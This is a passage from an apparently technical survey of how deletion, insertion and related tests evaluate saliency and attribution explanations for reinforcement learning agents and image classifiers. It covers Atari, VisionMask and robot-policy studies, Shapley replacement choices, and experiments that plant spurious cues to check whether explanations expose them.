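A DQN agent outputs an estimated return for each action instead of a probability. Huber and colleagues therefore measured the chosen action's estimated return, divided by its value on the full screen, as they uncovered the screen 84 pixels at a time. They also measured the action's advantage, which is how much its estimated return exceeds the estimated value of the state. They filled hidden pixels with black in one version of the test and with random values in another, and included random maps for comparison.

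No method scored best in every test. With black pixels, SARFA had the best advantage scores in three of the four games, including 1.70 in Pac-Man, where random maps got 0.06. With random pixels, the random maps had better advantage scores than every method in the main comparison in both Frostbite and Space Invaders. Some methods scored better with random pixels after the researchers changed how those methods altered the image, but they then did poorly with black pixels.

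For estimated return, the full screen counts as 1. A score near 1 would mean that partly uncovered screens looked about as valuable to the agent as the complete one. Occlusion Sensitivity averaged 5.65 in Frostbite, so the pixels its maps picked out, shown on a black background, made the agent expect a far higher return than the real screen did. This counts as an excellent insertion score, but it is hard to see the maps as a faithful account of how the agent valued the real state.

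Huber and colleagues also checked whether the maps depend on what the agent has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. A map that barely changes when the trained weights are replaced contains little information about the policy. Most of the methods passed, but the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues did worse because its maps changed relatively little when the output layer was random.

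The cause was that method's formula for importance, which counts changes in the raw scores of all the actions. When Huber and colleagues measured only the change for the chosen action, the maps became much more dependent on the output layer. The check can expose a method that doesn't work, but passing it doesn't prove that a method works, because a map can change completely with the weights and still highlight the wrong features.

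### VisionMask

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024; presented at IJCAI 2025) reports deletion scores for a wider range of agents. Its method, VisionMask, is a second neural network trained to explain one particular agent. For each action, it produces a mask that gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the masks so that the agent still picks its original action when it sees only the highlighted pixels, and has no preference among actions when it sees only the rest. A penalty keeps the highlighted area small.

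They tested it on six environments: Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, the 3D shooter VizDoom and a highway driving simulator. The test sets had between 969 and 1,993 states. Four of the five competing methods were also in the Atari benchmark. The fifth, Explainer, is a trained network originally designed for image classifiers. The table gives deletion scores as percentages, and lower scores are better.

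| Method | Mario | Enduro | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | VizDoom | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 27.0 | 36.3 | 14.3 | 32.7 | 35.1 | 20.0 |
| RISE | 18.9 | 37.6 | 8.1 | 26.2 | 14.6 | 20.0 |
| Blurring (Greydanus and colleagues) | 56.4 | 34.6 | 14.4 | 39.1 | 20.7 | 20.9 |
| SARFA | 55.6 | 33.3 | 7.6 | 18.8 | 16.7 | 20.4 |
| Explainer | 23.6 | 34.2 | 13.4 | 19.6 | 14.4 | 20.4 |
| VisionMask | 20.4 | 32.9 | 6.4 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 19.8 |

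VisionMask has the best deletion score in every environment except Mario, where RISE scores better. It also has the best insertion score in all six environments. Its insertion lead is large in Mario (67.6, against 49.0 for Explainer) and tiny in Highway (25.8, against 25.6 for SARFA).

Several of the deletion margins are so small that they are weak evidence that one method is better than another. VisionMask leads the runner-up by 0.2 points in VizDoom and Highway and by 0.4 in Enduro, and Zuo and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. They also don't include a random ranking for comparison, so it is hard to judge how good any of the scores are in absolute terms.

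The Highway column is probably very weak evidence about the explanations. The Highway agent has five actions, so each would have a probability of 20% if the agent had no preference, and every deletion score in the column is within a point of 20. The insertion scores are not much higher, at 22 to 26. This suggests that the action probabilities were nearly equal even on the unaltered screen, which can easily happen when softmax converts a DQN agent's estimated returns into probabilities. A deletion test can measure little when the chosen action's original probability is barely above chance.

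VisionMask also had an advantage over the methods that only perturb the image, because its training objective is close to what insertion and deletion measure. Both the training and the tests fill hidden pixels with a reference value, normally the game's background. Some of VisionMask's lead may therefore come from training on something very like the test. I think the insertion result in Mario is too large to dismiss for this reason, but a test that none of the methods had trained for would make the comparison more convincing.

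The Mario result for RISE illustrates that the deletion score depends only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Zuo and colleagues complain that RISE's maps include almost all pixels, which makes them useless to look at. But a nearly uniform map can still get the best score if its slight differences put the right pixels first.

The paper also notes that nobody has ground-truth explanations for these agents, which is why it relies on such measures. The table therefore compares six ways of explaining the same agent. It does not compare different agents or show whether an agent's features were the intended ones.

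In one Mario example from Zuo and colleagues, Mario stands between two bricks and jumps to the right. VisionMask gives the bricks importance scores of about 25% and 29%, and gives a bush, which is scenery in Super Mario Bros, about 25%. Zuo and colleagues removed the bricks from the picture, found that the agent no longer jumped, and concluded that the bricks may have caused the jump. This is a sensible test of the expected explanation, but someone looking for a shortcut would want to remove the bush. A good average deletion score for VisionMask would be a reason to take the bush's 25% seriously.

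### Deleting inputs while a robot carries on

All the scores described so far measure a single decision. The researcher alters a state, records the policy's output and discards the altered state. An agent in use would keep acting, and might recover from a bad action or fail because of a small mistake.

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measure the result of the whole task instead. Their policy, OpenVLA-OFT, controls a simulated robot arm using two cameras, readings of the arm's position and a written instruction. It learned from demonstrations, not rewards, but the test would work the same way for a reinforcement learning agent. They split one successful run of each of 30 tasks into three to six phases, at points where the robot's movements changed. Each deletion covers one type of input during one phase, such as the wrist camera during the second phase.

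IMPACT-VLA deletes a unit, which is one input during one phase of the task, by replacing that input with an average one (for a camera, the average image) throughout the phase and rerunning the task from the start. The robot acts on the altered input, which changes the scene and therefore its later observations. IMPACT-VLA ranks the units by their Shapley values, with task success as the payoff. It estimates these values from 128 random orders of the units, which takes 2,688 reruns for a task with 20 units.

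They then deleted the top one to five units in each ranking and measured the *loss* of success, so a higher deletion figure is better here.

| Ranking | Deletion (95% interval) | Insertion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 (0.746 to 0.861) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.163) |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 (0.743 to 0.846) | 0.082 (0.035 to 0.144) |
| Effect of deleting each unit alone | 0.780 (0.697 to 0.851) | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035) |
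| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 (0.548 to 0.777) | 0.030 (0.002 to 0.062) |
| Random order | 0.278 (0.228 to 0.325) | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.009) |

IMPACT-VLA and the ranking by immediate change in the action were tested on the same tasks, so their results can be compared as paired differences. The interval for the paired difference excludes zero, although the two individual intervals overlap. The inputs that change the next action most are not always the ones the task depends on. An ordinary deletion score measures only the change in the next action, which makes it questionable evidence of what an agent needs to succeed.

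IMPACT-VLA's advantage over simpler reruns is less clear. Deleting each unit by itself and recording the loss of success gives 0.780, which Kim and Park don't find clearly different from IMPACT-VLA's 0.810. IMPACT-VLA does better on insertion, but all the insertion scores are low because the robot rarely succeeds with five or fewer of its inputs intact.

These units are also very coarse. Knowing that the wrist camera matters in the second phase doesn't show whether the policy uses the object in the picture or something next to it. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, run a similar test on regions of the camera image, with a different robot policy. They cover the regions highlighted in their method's heat map while the robot works, and select the regions again each time the policy plans its next few movements. They also cover random regions of the same size, because otherwise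 a failure might only show that the robot cannot work with so much of its view missing.

On the Meta-World tasks, their maps did better than random regions and a simpler method based on the network's attention weights, until so much of the image was covered that the effect levelled off. On the LIBERO tasks, which Kim and Park also used, the maps easily beat random regions but did better than the simpler method only when more than half of the image patches were kept.

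Agrawal and colleagues motivate this work with a robot that handles glassware. The robot's success rate cannot show whether it grasps a glass by using the glass's position and shape or a cue that happened to accompany the glass in training, such as the stand that holds it. They argue that an attribution method can. If the policy relied on the stand, a faithful map would highlight the stand, and covering it would make the grasp fail, so the map would score well. A faithful map would also score well if the policy relied on the glass. A good score is therefore a reason to trust the map, but an engineer would have to look at the map itself to discover that the robot depends on the stand.

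## What must hold for a sharp drop to count as evidence

When deleting the top-ranked features sharply lowers the probability of an action, concluding that the policy depends on those features requires seven assumptions. A deletion score alone cannot confirm any of them. For some, the usual remedy makes another assumption less likely to hold.

### The replacement removes information and adds none

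In the simplified Pong, 0 is a valid height, so setting the opponent's paddle to 0 moves it to the bottom of the screen instead of hiding it. Policy B follows that paddle, so it then moves down with probability 0.95, and its probability of moving up falls from 0.98 to 0.05. Averaged over the paddle's ten possible heights, B's probability of moving up in this state is 0.65. The fall from 0.98 to 0.65 can fairly count as the effect of losing the information. The further fall from 0.65 to 0.05, nearly two thirds of the total, is the effect of giving the policy a false height.

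Suppose the researcher replaces features with 5, near the middle of the screen, instead of 0. Under the correct ranking (opponent's paddle, own paddle, ball, displayed score), the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.88 after the first replacement and to 0.50 after the second, then stays there. The deletion score is 0.66. When the replacement was 0, the false ranking, with the ball first, got a better score of 0.57, and even the average random ranking did slightly better than 0.66.

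The choice of value can also change which feature seems to matter. The table shows policy B's probability of moving up, originally 0.98, after a single feature is deleted.

| Replacement value | Opponent's paddle deleted | Own paddle deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

With 0, only the opponent's paddle seems to support the action. With 7 or 9, only the agent's own paddle seems to, so a researcher looking for a shortcut would find no sign of one.

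In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found similar instability in a standard image classifier. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photos and varied only the replacement: random noise, a single value such as zero, an average or shuffle of nearby pixels, or an image with part of its frequency content removed. The methods' ranking changed so much that a researcher could pick a replacement to favour a particular method.

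They also show that the problem arises for a simple weighted sum. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting the features to zero lowers the output by 3 and 5 respectively, so the ranking with x₂ first gets the best deletion score. Adding the same amount of random noise to each feature moves the output three times as far for x₁ as for x₂, so the best order now depends on the weights alone. (Their proof for noise has a sign error. Noise that can only raise a feature favours the ranking that starts with the smallest weights, not the largest. The best ranking still depends on the replacement.)

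Ideally, a replacement would remove information without creating an image unlike anything the network saw in training. Picard and colleagues measured how far the network's raw class scores fell, and how far the altered image lay from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted a class when the replacement filled the whole image. They proposed an image optimised so that the network's last layer receives no signal, which balanced the two measures better. But this image must be computed separately for each network and requires access to the network's internals.

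The order of methods is not always so unstable. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, compared three attribution methods on one classifier, using noise, zeros and blurring. Their own method's score fell from 0.466 with zeros to 0.261 with blurring, but the order of the methods stayed the same in all three cases. However, there are fewer ways for the order to change with three methods than with fifteen.

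*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method makes assumptions like these, and that papers should report them along with the heat map. For a policy with a few numerical inputs, a researcher can also try every plausible value. Trying all ten heights on policy B would quickly show that both paddles matter.

### The policy responds sensibly to inputs it never met

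Replacing inputs with ordinary values can still produce an unusual combination. For example, a third Pong policy might follow the ball as long as the ball and the opponent's paddle are within four heights of each other, and otherwise move down with probability 0.95. In normal play the two stay close, so this policy behaves like policy A. But if a researcher sets the opponent's paddle to 0 while the ball is at 7, the probability of moving up falls from 0.98 to 0.05, as it does for policy B. The drop is real, but it shows how the policy behaves in a situation that almost never occurs in play.

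Picard and colleagues credit this objection to a 2019 paper by Sara Hooker and colleagues, who argued that performance could fall after deletion because information is missing or because the input is unlike the training data. In Hooker's remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the researcher deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new classifier on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new classifier was trained on altered images, a loss of accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels contained information it needed.

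ROAR measures how well a new agent can learn to perform without a feature, but an auditor needs to know whether a finished policy uses that feature. In Pong, an agent trained without the opponent's paddle can learn to follow the ball, and an agent trained without the ball can follow the opponent's paddle and do nearly as well. ROAR would therefore rate both features as dispensable, without showing which one policy B uses.

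Retraining is also awkward because an agent gathers its own data. A classifier can be retrained on the same images with some pixels removed, but a retrained agent will act differently from the old one and so visit different states. Beechey and colleagues add that training on a subset of the features may not converge, because the agent can no longer tell some states apart. Even if it converges, they note, the new policy solves a different problem. It may act very differently from how the original would have acted with features missing, especially if the original was far from optimal.

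Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the data problem by leaving the original policy unchanged and training a second network to predict its action probabilities from states with random subsets of features hidden. They replace each hidden feature with a value that never occurs in play. Because this value appears throughout the second network's training, the network learns to treat it as missing information. Many full states look the same once some features are hidden, so the network's best prediction is the policy's average action probability over those states. This average is well defined, but it describes what the visible features reveal about the action, not how the policy would respond if a feature changed.

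Perhaps the most thorough solution is to train the original model to handle inputs with parts deleted. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a language model from the company Guide Labs that learns by filling in words hidden behind a special marker. Because the marker appears in many contexts during training, hiding a word to measure its influence does not give the model an unfamiliar kind of input. They argue that an explanation is faithful only if it relies on changes that training has prepared the model for.

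The same could work for agents, but Beechey and colleagues describe an earlier attempt that had to limit how many features were hidden to keep learning stable. That limit matters because some features become important only when many others are missing. Also, an auditor who receives a finished policy cannot change its training.

### Features do not stand in for one another

One way to keep altered states realistic is to draw the missing feature from the values it usually takes given the values of the visible features. Beechey and colleagues prefer this approach, called conditional replacement, and the second network learns to approximate it.

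In the simplified Pong, drawing replacement values from similar states can hide a shortcut completely. The ball and the opponent's paddle were level in 98 of the 100 recorded states. If a researcher deletes the opponent's paddle from a state with the ball at height 7 and draws a new paddle height from similar states, the new height will almost always be 7 again. Policy B's probability of moving up stays between 0.96 and 0.98, so the policy appears to ignore the opponent's paddle even though it follows it.

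Picard and colleagues describe a case like this for images. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a researcher uses an image generator to fill in deleted regions realistically. Because the rest of the picture is snowy, the generator fills the gap with snow whether the researcher deletes the snow or the dog, so the misleading cue stays in the image throughout the test.

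Independent replacement instead draws the missing feature without regard to the visible ones. To see how much the choice matters for Shapley values, suppose that the ball and the opponent's paddle are always level, with every height equally likely, and that the agent's paddle is fixed at 3. Dividing the credit for moving up between the two features, with both of them at 7, gives these values:

| Policy | Replacement | Ball | Opponent's paddle |
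|---|---|---|---|
| A (follows the ball) | conditional | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| B (follows the opponent's paddle) | conditional | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| A (follows the ball) | independent | 0.33 | 0 |
| B (follows the opponent's paddle) | independent | 0 | 0.33 |

With conditional replacement, nobody could tell the two policies apart, whereas independent replacement separates them cleanly.

The road-sign example of Beechey and colleagues shows the same effect. A vehicle passes two junctions, with signs reading "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", and follows the direction on each sign. But conditional replacement divides the credit equally between direction and distance, because on this route the distance predicts the turn just as well.

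Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional replacement because independent draws can produce impossible states, where the policy's output has no clear meaning. A second reason is that the conditional average is closer to the original policy, in squared error on the action probabilities, than any other policy that sees only the visible features. They also see little practical benefit in giving zero credit to unused features, because neural networks tend to use every input a little.

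The first reason is the strongest, but how much it matters depends on the environment. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle can be at different heights, and someone looking for a shortcut needs to know what the agent does then. For that purpose, independent replacement seems better wherever the resulting combinations could occur. Where they couldn't, a researcher can delete the correlated features as a group, which would show that the policy uses something in the group but not which feature.

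### The ranking did not come from the procedure that scores it

Huber and colleagues avoided the deletion test because it resembles the way many saliency methods make their maps, but their insertion test has a milder form of the same problem. They tried 4,918 parameter settings for the saliency methods and, among those that took no more than three seconds per map, chose the ones that scored best on the insertion measure. This was sensible, since researchers usually adjust the settings until the maps look right, and how a map looks may have nothing to do with the agent. But some of each method's final score comes from tuning on the measure used to score it.

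Some recent methods train directly on the deletion and insertion measures. Møller and colleagues train a network to rank pixels. They repeatedly keep a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replace the rest, and reward the network if the classifier still supports its original answer. During training they use zeros, blur or noise as replacements, and in the main evaluation they use zeros for deletion and blur for insertion. Their method had the best average score over four image classifiers, 0.494 against 0.422 for RISE, although it came fifth on one of them.

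They argue that if people want explanations with a low deletion area and a high insertion area, optimising these directly is the principled approach. They also train with several replacements and test on other measures. On one classifier, setting the top-ranked 17% of the image to zero was enough on average to change the predicted class, compared with 24% for RISE, but this is still a deletion test. In a more independent test, they randomised the classifier's weights and their maps changed almost completely, so the maps do depend on the classifier.

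*Learn to Rank*, by Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), also trains on both measures and can adjust its explanation further for each image. Three such adjustments improved the deletion score from 0.138 to 0.122 and the insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649. Each adjustment optimises the explanation on the same image used to score it.

Schinagl and colleagues warn that optimising individual pixels could lead the method to exploit fine-grained artefacts and weaknesses in the classifier. To reduce this risk, they rank larger regions during training, vary the size and position of those regions, and penalise isolated peaks. They also describe deletion and insertion as proxies for explanation quality.

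Optimising the deletion score can produce a wrong ranking even without artefacts. In the simplified Pong, the ranking of policy B's features with the lowest deletion score wrongly puts the agent's own paddle last. That ranking also scores slightly better on insertion than the correct one (0.935 against 0.926), so a method that optimised both measures perfectly would still report that B's own paddle matters least.

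A good score still has value, because a ranking that lowers the probability quickly has identified inputs that affect the policy. But the score is a poor basis for comparing explanations when only one of them was trained for the test, as with VisionMask.

### A changed action matters for the episode

A feature can determine which actions an agent takes without affecting how well it performs. Beechey and colleagues therefore distinguish three things to explain: the agent's behaviour (the probability of an action), its outcomes (such as its future return), and predictions of those outcomes.

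To explain an outcome, they hide features from the agent whenever it visits the state being explained, let it see everything elsewhere, and calculate the expected return. In the road-sign example, the vehicle loses one point for each turn and earns ten for reaching the destination. At the first junction, the left and right routes to the destination are equally long, so the return is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns. The direction on the sign determines the turn, but the direction's Shapley value for the outcome is zero. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map, so the expected return falls from 9 to 4 if the vehicle has to guess. If the vehicle uses only the direction on the sign, that feature gets credit for all 5 points. A deletion test on the action probabilities would give the same result at both junctions.

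Explaining a prediction also differs from explaining an outcome. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a noughts-and-crosses agent that always draws against a perfect opponent. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. Those two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because the agent would lose if it missed them. But the agent predicts a draw in every position it reaches, so no square gets any credit for the prediction. Several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's predicted returns, and Beechey and colleagues warn against reading such results as explanations of behaviour.

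Hiding a feature in only one state can still understate its importance. A Pong agent that loses sight of the ball for one step can usually correct its position on the next, so the return hardly changes, but it will miss most shots if it never sees the ball. Closed-loop tests like Kim and Park's, which withheld a robot's input for a whole phase of a task, come closer to measuring reliance on a feature that the agent needs throughout.

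### The tested states resemble those in use

The size of a drop depends heavily on the state. Suppose a researcher replaces the opponent's paddle height of 7 with 5. If the agent's own paddle is at 0, policy B's probability of moving up falls by less than 0.01, since both heights are well above it. If the agent's paddle is at 6, the same replacement lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27.

Huber and colleagues needed ten Pac-Man states to stand in for 1,000 while they tuned their methods. They compared randomly chosen sets with sets chosen by a variant of HIGHLIGHTS, which picks important moments and can also require them to differ from one another. For each set, they ranked 28 versions of one saliency method and checked how well the ranking matched the one from all 1,000 states. The sets of important moments did worse than random ones unless the moments were required to be very different.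 A test that concentrates on the most important moments of play may therefore give misleading results about play as a whole.

Averaging over all of normal play can also hide a feature's influence. Beechey and colleagues prove that, with conditional replacement, every feature's average Shapley value for an action is zero over the states the policy visits. In Pong, a high ball makes moving up more likely and a low ball makes it less likely, so the two effects cancel. A summary has to use absolute values or focus on particular states.

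A more basic problem is that the agent may encounter states in deployment that it has never visited. Beechey and Şimşek prove that their method can recover exact Shapley values, given a flexible enough network and perfect training, but only for states that the policy visits with nonzero probability. If a new opponent in Pong holds its paddle still until the last moment, most of the resulting states may fall outside that guarantee. These are the states in which the agent would fail if it followed the opponent's paddle.

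A researcher who can anticipate such changes should include them in the test, for instance by recording games against several opponents. For changes nobody anticipated, a deletion test on familiar states is weak evidence.

### The deleted region is what a person says it is

A deletion test removes pixels or numbers, but people describe the result in terms of objects. If a researcher blacks out a square around the ball as it leaves the opponent's paddle, the square may also cover part of the paddle. The drop would then result from deleting both, even if the researcher reports that the agent relied on the ball.

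An algorithm often decides where one region ends and the next begins. Huber and colleagues found that LIME depended so much on how it divides the screen into segments that they tuned it with three segmentation methods. Schinagl and colleagues criticise methods that score square patches because the resulting maps are blocky and extend into the background. Their own maps follow object outlines much more closely, which makes it easier to tell what the maps highlight.

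A map with sharper outlines isn't necessarily more faithful, though. The network that produces these maps contains a large vision model, separate from the classifier being explained. Some of the sharpness could come from what that model has learned about objects, even if the classifier responds to less clearly defined regions. Training the network on the classifier's responses should limit this effect, but the training also favours compact regions.

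The problem remains even when the inputs have names. Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, correctly predicting the effect of changing a variable, from semantic faithfulness, having a label that describes what the variable contains. In their example, a model's internal variable is labeled "sports" but also contains information about gender. An explanation could perfectly predict the effect of changing this variable and still mislead anyone who relies on the label.

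An agent's inputs can have the same defect. Suppose the program that locates objects in Pong guesses the ball's height from the opponent's paddle when the ball is hard to see. The input labelled "ball" would then sometimes contain the paddle's height. A deletion test would correctly show that the agent depends on this input, but a designer would wrongly conclude that the agent was following the ball. To find this fault, the designer would have to move the real ball and the real paddle separately and check how the input changes.

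### From sensitivity to intention

If all seven assumptions hold, a sharp drop shows that the policy's actions are sensitive to the deleted inputs in states like the ones tested, and that this sensitivity affects how well the agent does. Policies A and B could pass such a test equally well.

Calling B's reliance on the opponent's paddle a fault requires a separate judgement about what a Pong agent ought to use, which is not always obvious. In the full game, the angle of a shot depends on where the ball strikes the paddle, so a good player has reason to watch the opponent's paddle just before it hits the ball. A designer might therefore approve of an agent that uses the paddle to predict the next shot, but not of one that follows the paddle because it happens to be level with the ball. Deleting the paddle could cause a sharp drop for either agent.

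## Experiments in which the agent was given a wrong feature on purpose

Researchers cannot check a saliency map against an independent record of what an ordinary trained network depends on, because no such record exists. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that the models researchers fully understand, such as short rule lists, are too simple to test an explanation method properly, and that nobody knows the right explanation for the networks that need explaining. Most studies of agents rely on visual judgement instead. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they typically make maps for one agent in a few states and interpret its strategy from what the maps highlight.

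Planting a wrong feature gives the researcher a partly known answer against which to test an explanation method. The researcher adds a cue to the training data that predicts the right action but has nothing to do with the task. There is then good reason to expect the trained agent to use the cue, and changing the cue to see whether the agent's output changes can confirm this. The researcher should also train a control agent on data where the same cue is present but predicts nothing. A good explanation method should flag the cue for the first agent and not for the second. Without the control, a method that highlights every conspicuous object would pass the test.

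### Hint pixels in Atari games

Greydanus and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind. They added hint pixels to the top of each game frame, one per action, and lit the pixel for the action that a strong "expert" agent was most likely to take. They then trained new agents to imitate the expert from these frames, which an agent could do by using the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself.

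After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. But their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games.

This is evidence that a saliency map can expose a shortcut, but the case was an easy one. The hint pixels were visible and separate from the game, so the method could blur them without changing anything else. They also showed the expert's choice at every step, which makes them a much stronger cue than most shortcuts. The agents learned by imitation instead of from rewards, and the paper doesn't report scrambling the hints to confirm that the agents' actions depended on them.

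Greydanus and colleagues also surveyed 31 students about two Breakout agents, one trained with real hints and one control. The students watched plain videos of both agents, then the same videos with saliency maps, and each time said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Agent with real hints | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency maps | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

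With the maps, 18 students chose the control agent as more robust, up from 11. From the plain videos, 67.7% thought that the agent with real hints mainly used the ball to make its decisions. With the maps, 67.7% said it mainly used the hint pixels. Students who changed their choice generally explained that the other agent had attended to "the green dots", which suggests that nobody had told them what those pixels were for.

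No group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the change could come from a second viewing, though that seems unlikely to explain the answers about the hint pixels. A bigger limitation is that the students could compare the faulty agent with a sound one, which someone checking a single finished agent could not do.

### Cues that attract attention whether or not the model uses them

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) shows why the control agents matter. The researchers trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photos. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of the photos of each animal. The third had no watermarks.

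The first group of classifiers learned the shortcut. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, they scored 92 on photos with the same pattern of watermarks and 79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. But five common attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whichever version the classifier had trained on. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, depending on the method, while whether it had been a useful or irrelevant cue in training explained only 2% to 3%.

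Some of this importance may be real. A classifier that has never seen a watermark can still react to one, and the third group did slightly worse on watermarked photos. A classifier trained with irrelevant watermarks may also use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the picture, which is sensible. In both cases, the attribution would be faithful, but someone could mistake it for evidence of a shortcut.

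Clark and colleagues also got a result that is harder to defend when they reversed the number coding of the images, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. Classifiers trained on these images performed about as well as before, but for three of the five methods, adding the bright watermark tended to *lower* the importance of the area it covered. This is probably because such methods measure each pixel against a reference value, often 0, so pixels with small values can contribute little. Deletion tests have the same kind of problem with replacement values.

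This criticism applies less to the hint-pixel experiment, because the control agents also had hint pixels on the screen. A method that only highlighted conspicuous dots should have produced similar maps for both kinds of agent. However, Greydanus and colleagues compared the maps by eye and reported no measure of the difference. Clark and colleagues tested other attribution methods on classifiers with one standard architecture, so their figures don't apply directly to agents. But they warn that objects in Atari games tend to stand out sharply from plain backgrounds, which could make attributions look more successful than they are.

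### When the auditor does not know the cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person reading the explanation doesn't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays, or recognise dog breeds, and planted a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

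The researchers first confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut by adding the cue to images that a model had not assigned to the associated class and counting how often the model switched to that class. A model counted as relying on the cue if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then compared attribution maps using an index of visual similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four attribution methods for the hand X-rays with the text tag.

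| Maps compared | Similarity | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on a tagged image, and a map highlighting only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 | high |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on a tagged image | 0.51 to 0.68 | low |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on an untagged image | 0.35 to 0.75 | low |

The first row shows that the methods can find a visible tag when the auditor knows to supply tagged images. The second row shows a risk of false alarms, since the normal model's maps were moderately similar even though it didn't rely on the tag. With the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed the shortcut.

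The third row represents an auditor who has never thought of the tag and looks only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this auditor. Their numbers do not clearly support this conclusion, because three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which is weak similarity on their scale, so the two models' maps did differ. But an auditor with only one model would not see the difference, and might not know what it meant even if they did.

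Their study with 200 people addresses this more directly. The participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw an attribution map, some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and some saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has chosen. A control group saw only the model's predictions. Half of the conditions included a warning about possible spurious cues.

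Without the warning, the median rating for a model that relied on a cue was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. So the explanations made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. With the warning, the median was still 3 for attribution maps and influential training images. It fell to 2 only for TCAV, which requires the user to name the suspected cue.

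Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity index is a poor way to judge explanations. They constructed ideal heat maps that always marked the right feature and compared them with maps of pure noise. On the measure for unknown cues, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so the measure hardly distinguished them.

One proposed method is to train a second classifier to judge from an explanation whether the model behind it relies on the planted cue. For each cue, the experiment used 100 models trained to rely on it and 100 that didn't. The second classifier was trained on 70 of each and tested on the rest. With heat maps of simple shapes, it was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was higher, at 84% to 90%, on images from the class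 associated with the cue when the cue was missing.

This shows that explanations can contain information about a shortcut even when the cue is not in the picture. Cardozo and colleagues argue that people often cannot see this information. But their classifier had learned from many labelled explanations of models with exactly the same cue, so the cue was unknown to it only in the sense that nobody had described it in words. A real auditor with a single finished agent has no such examples to learn from.

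### Planted preferences, and explanations that predict what the agent will do

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, planted preferences instead of cues in reinforcement learning agents. They trained three policies with different rewards in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Diamond Seeker got extra reward for progress towards diamonds, Item Hoarder got extra reward for a larger inventory, and Pacifist lost reward for attacking monsters. Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question, such as "Why does the model not run away from monsters?"

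The unusual preferences matter because the explanations come from a language model, which already has a lot of information about games of this kind. Without examining the policy, it could guess that an agent crafts a pickaxe to mine stone. Kim and colleagues found signs of such guessing in a second test, on classifiers for standard datasets about diabetes, credit and criminal reoffending. A language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74 for faithfulness, compared with 0.70 for their own method and 0.5 for chance. When they retrained each classifier without its most important feature, the language model's score fell (to 0.68 according to the text, or 0.60 according to the table), while their method scored 0.71.

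The benchmark scores an explanation against what the policy actually does, because the policy may have learned something other than what the researchers rewarded. An evaluator language model reads the explanation and derives five predictions from it. Each consists of a claim, a change to the game state, and the action the policy is expected to take after that change. The researchers then make each change, run the policy, and count how many of the predicted actions were right.

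Their own method, FAX (Faithful Agentic XAI), tests an explanation in a similar way before showing it to the user. A language model first drafts an explanation using SHAP values, a summary of important moments, counterfactual states, and edits to the current state. It then splits the draft into separate claims and notes the evidence for each. For claims with weak evidence, it plans up to three tests, using only edits and counterfactuals because their results come directly from running the policy.

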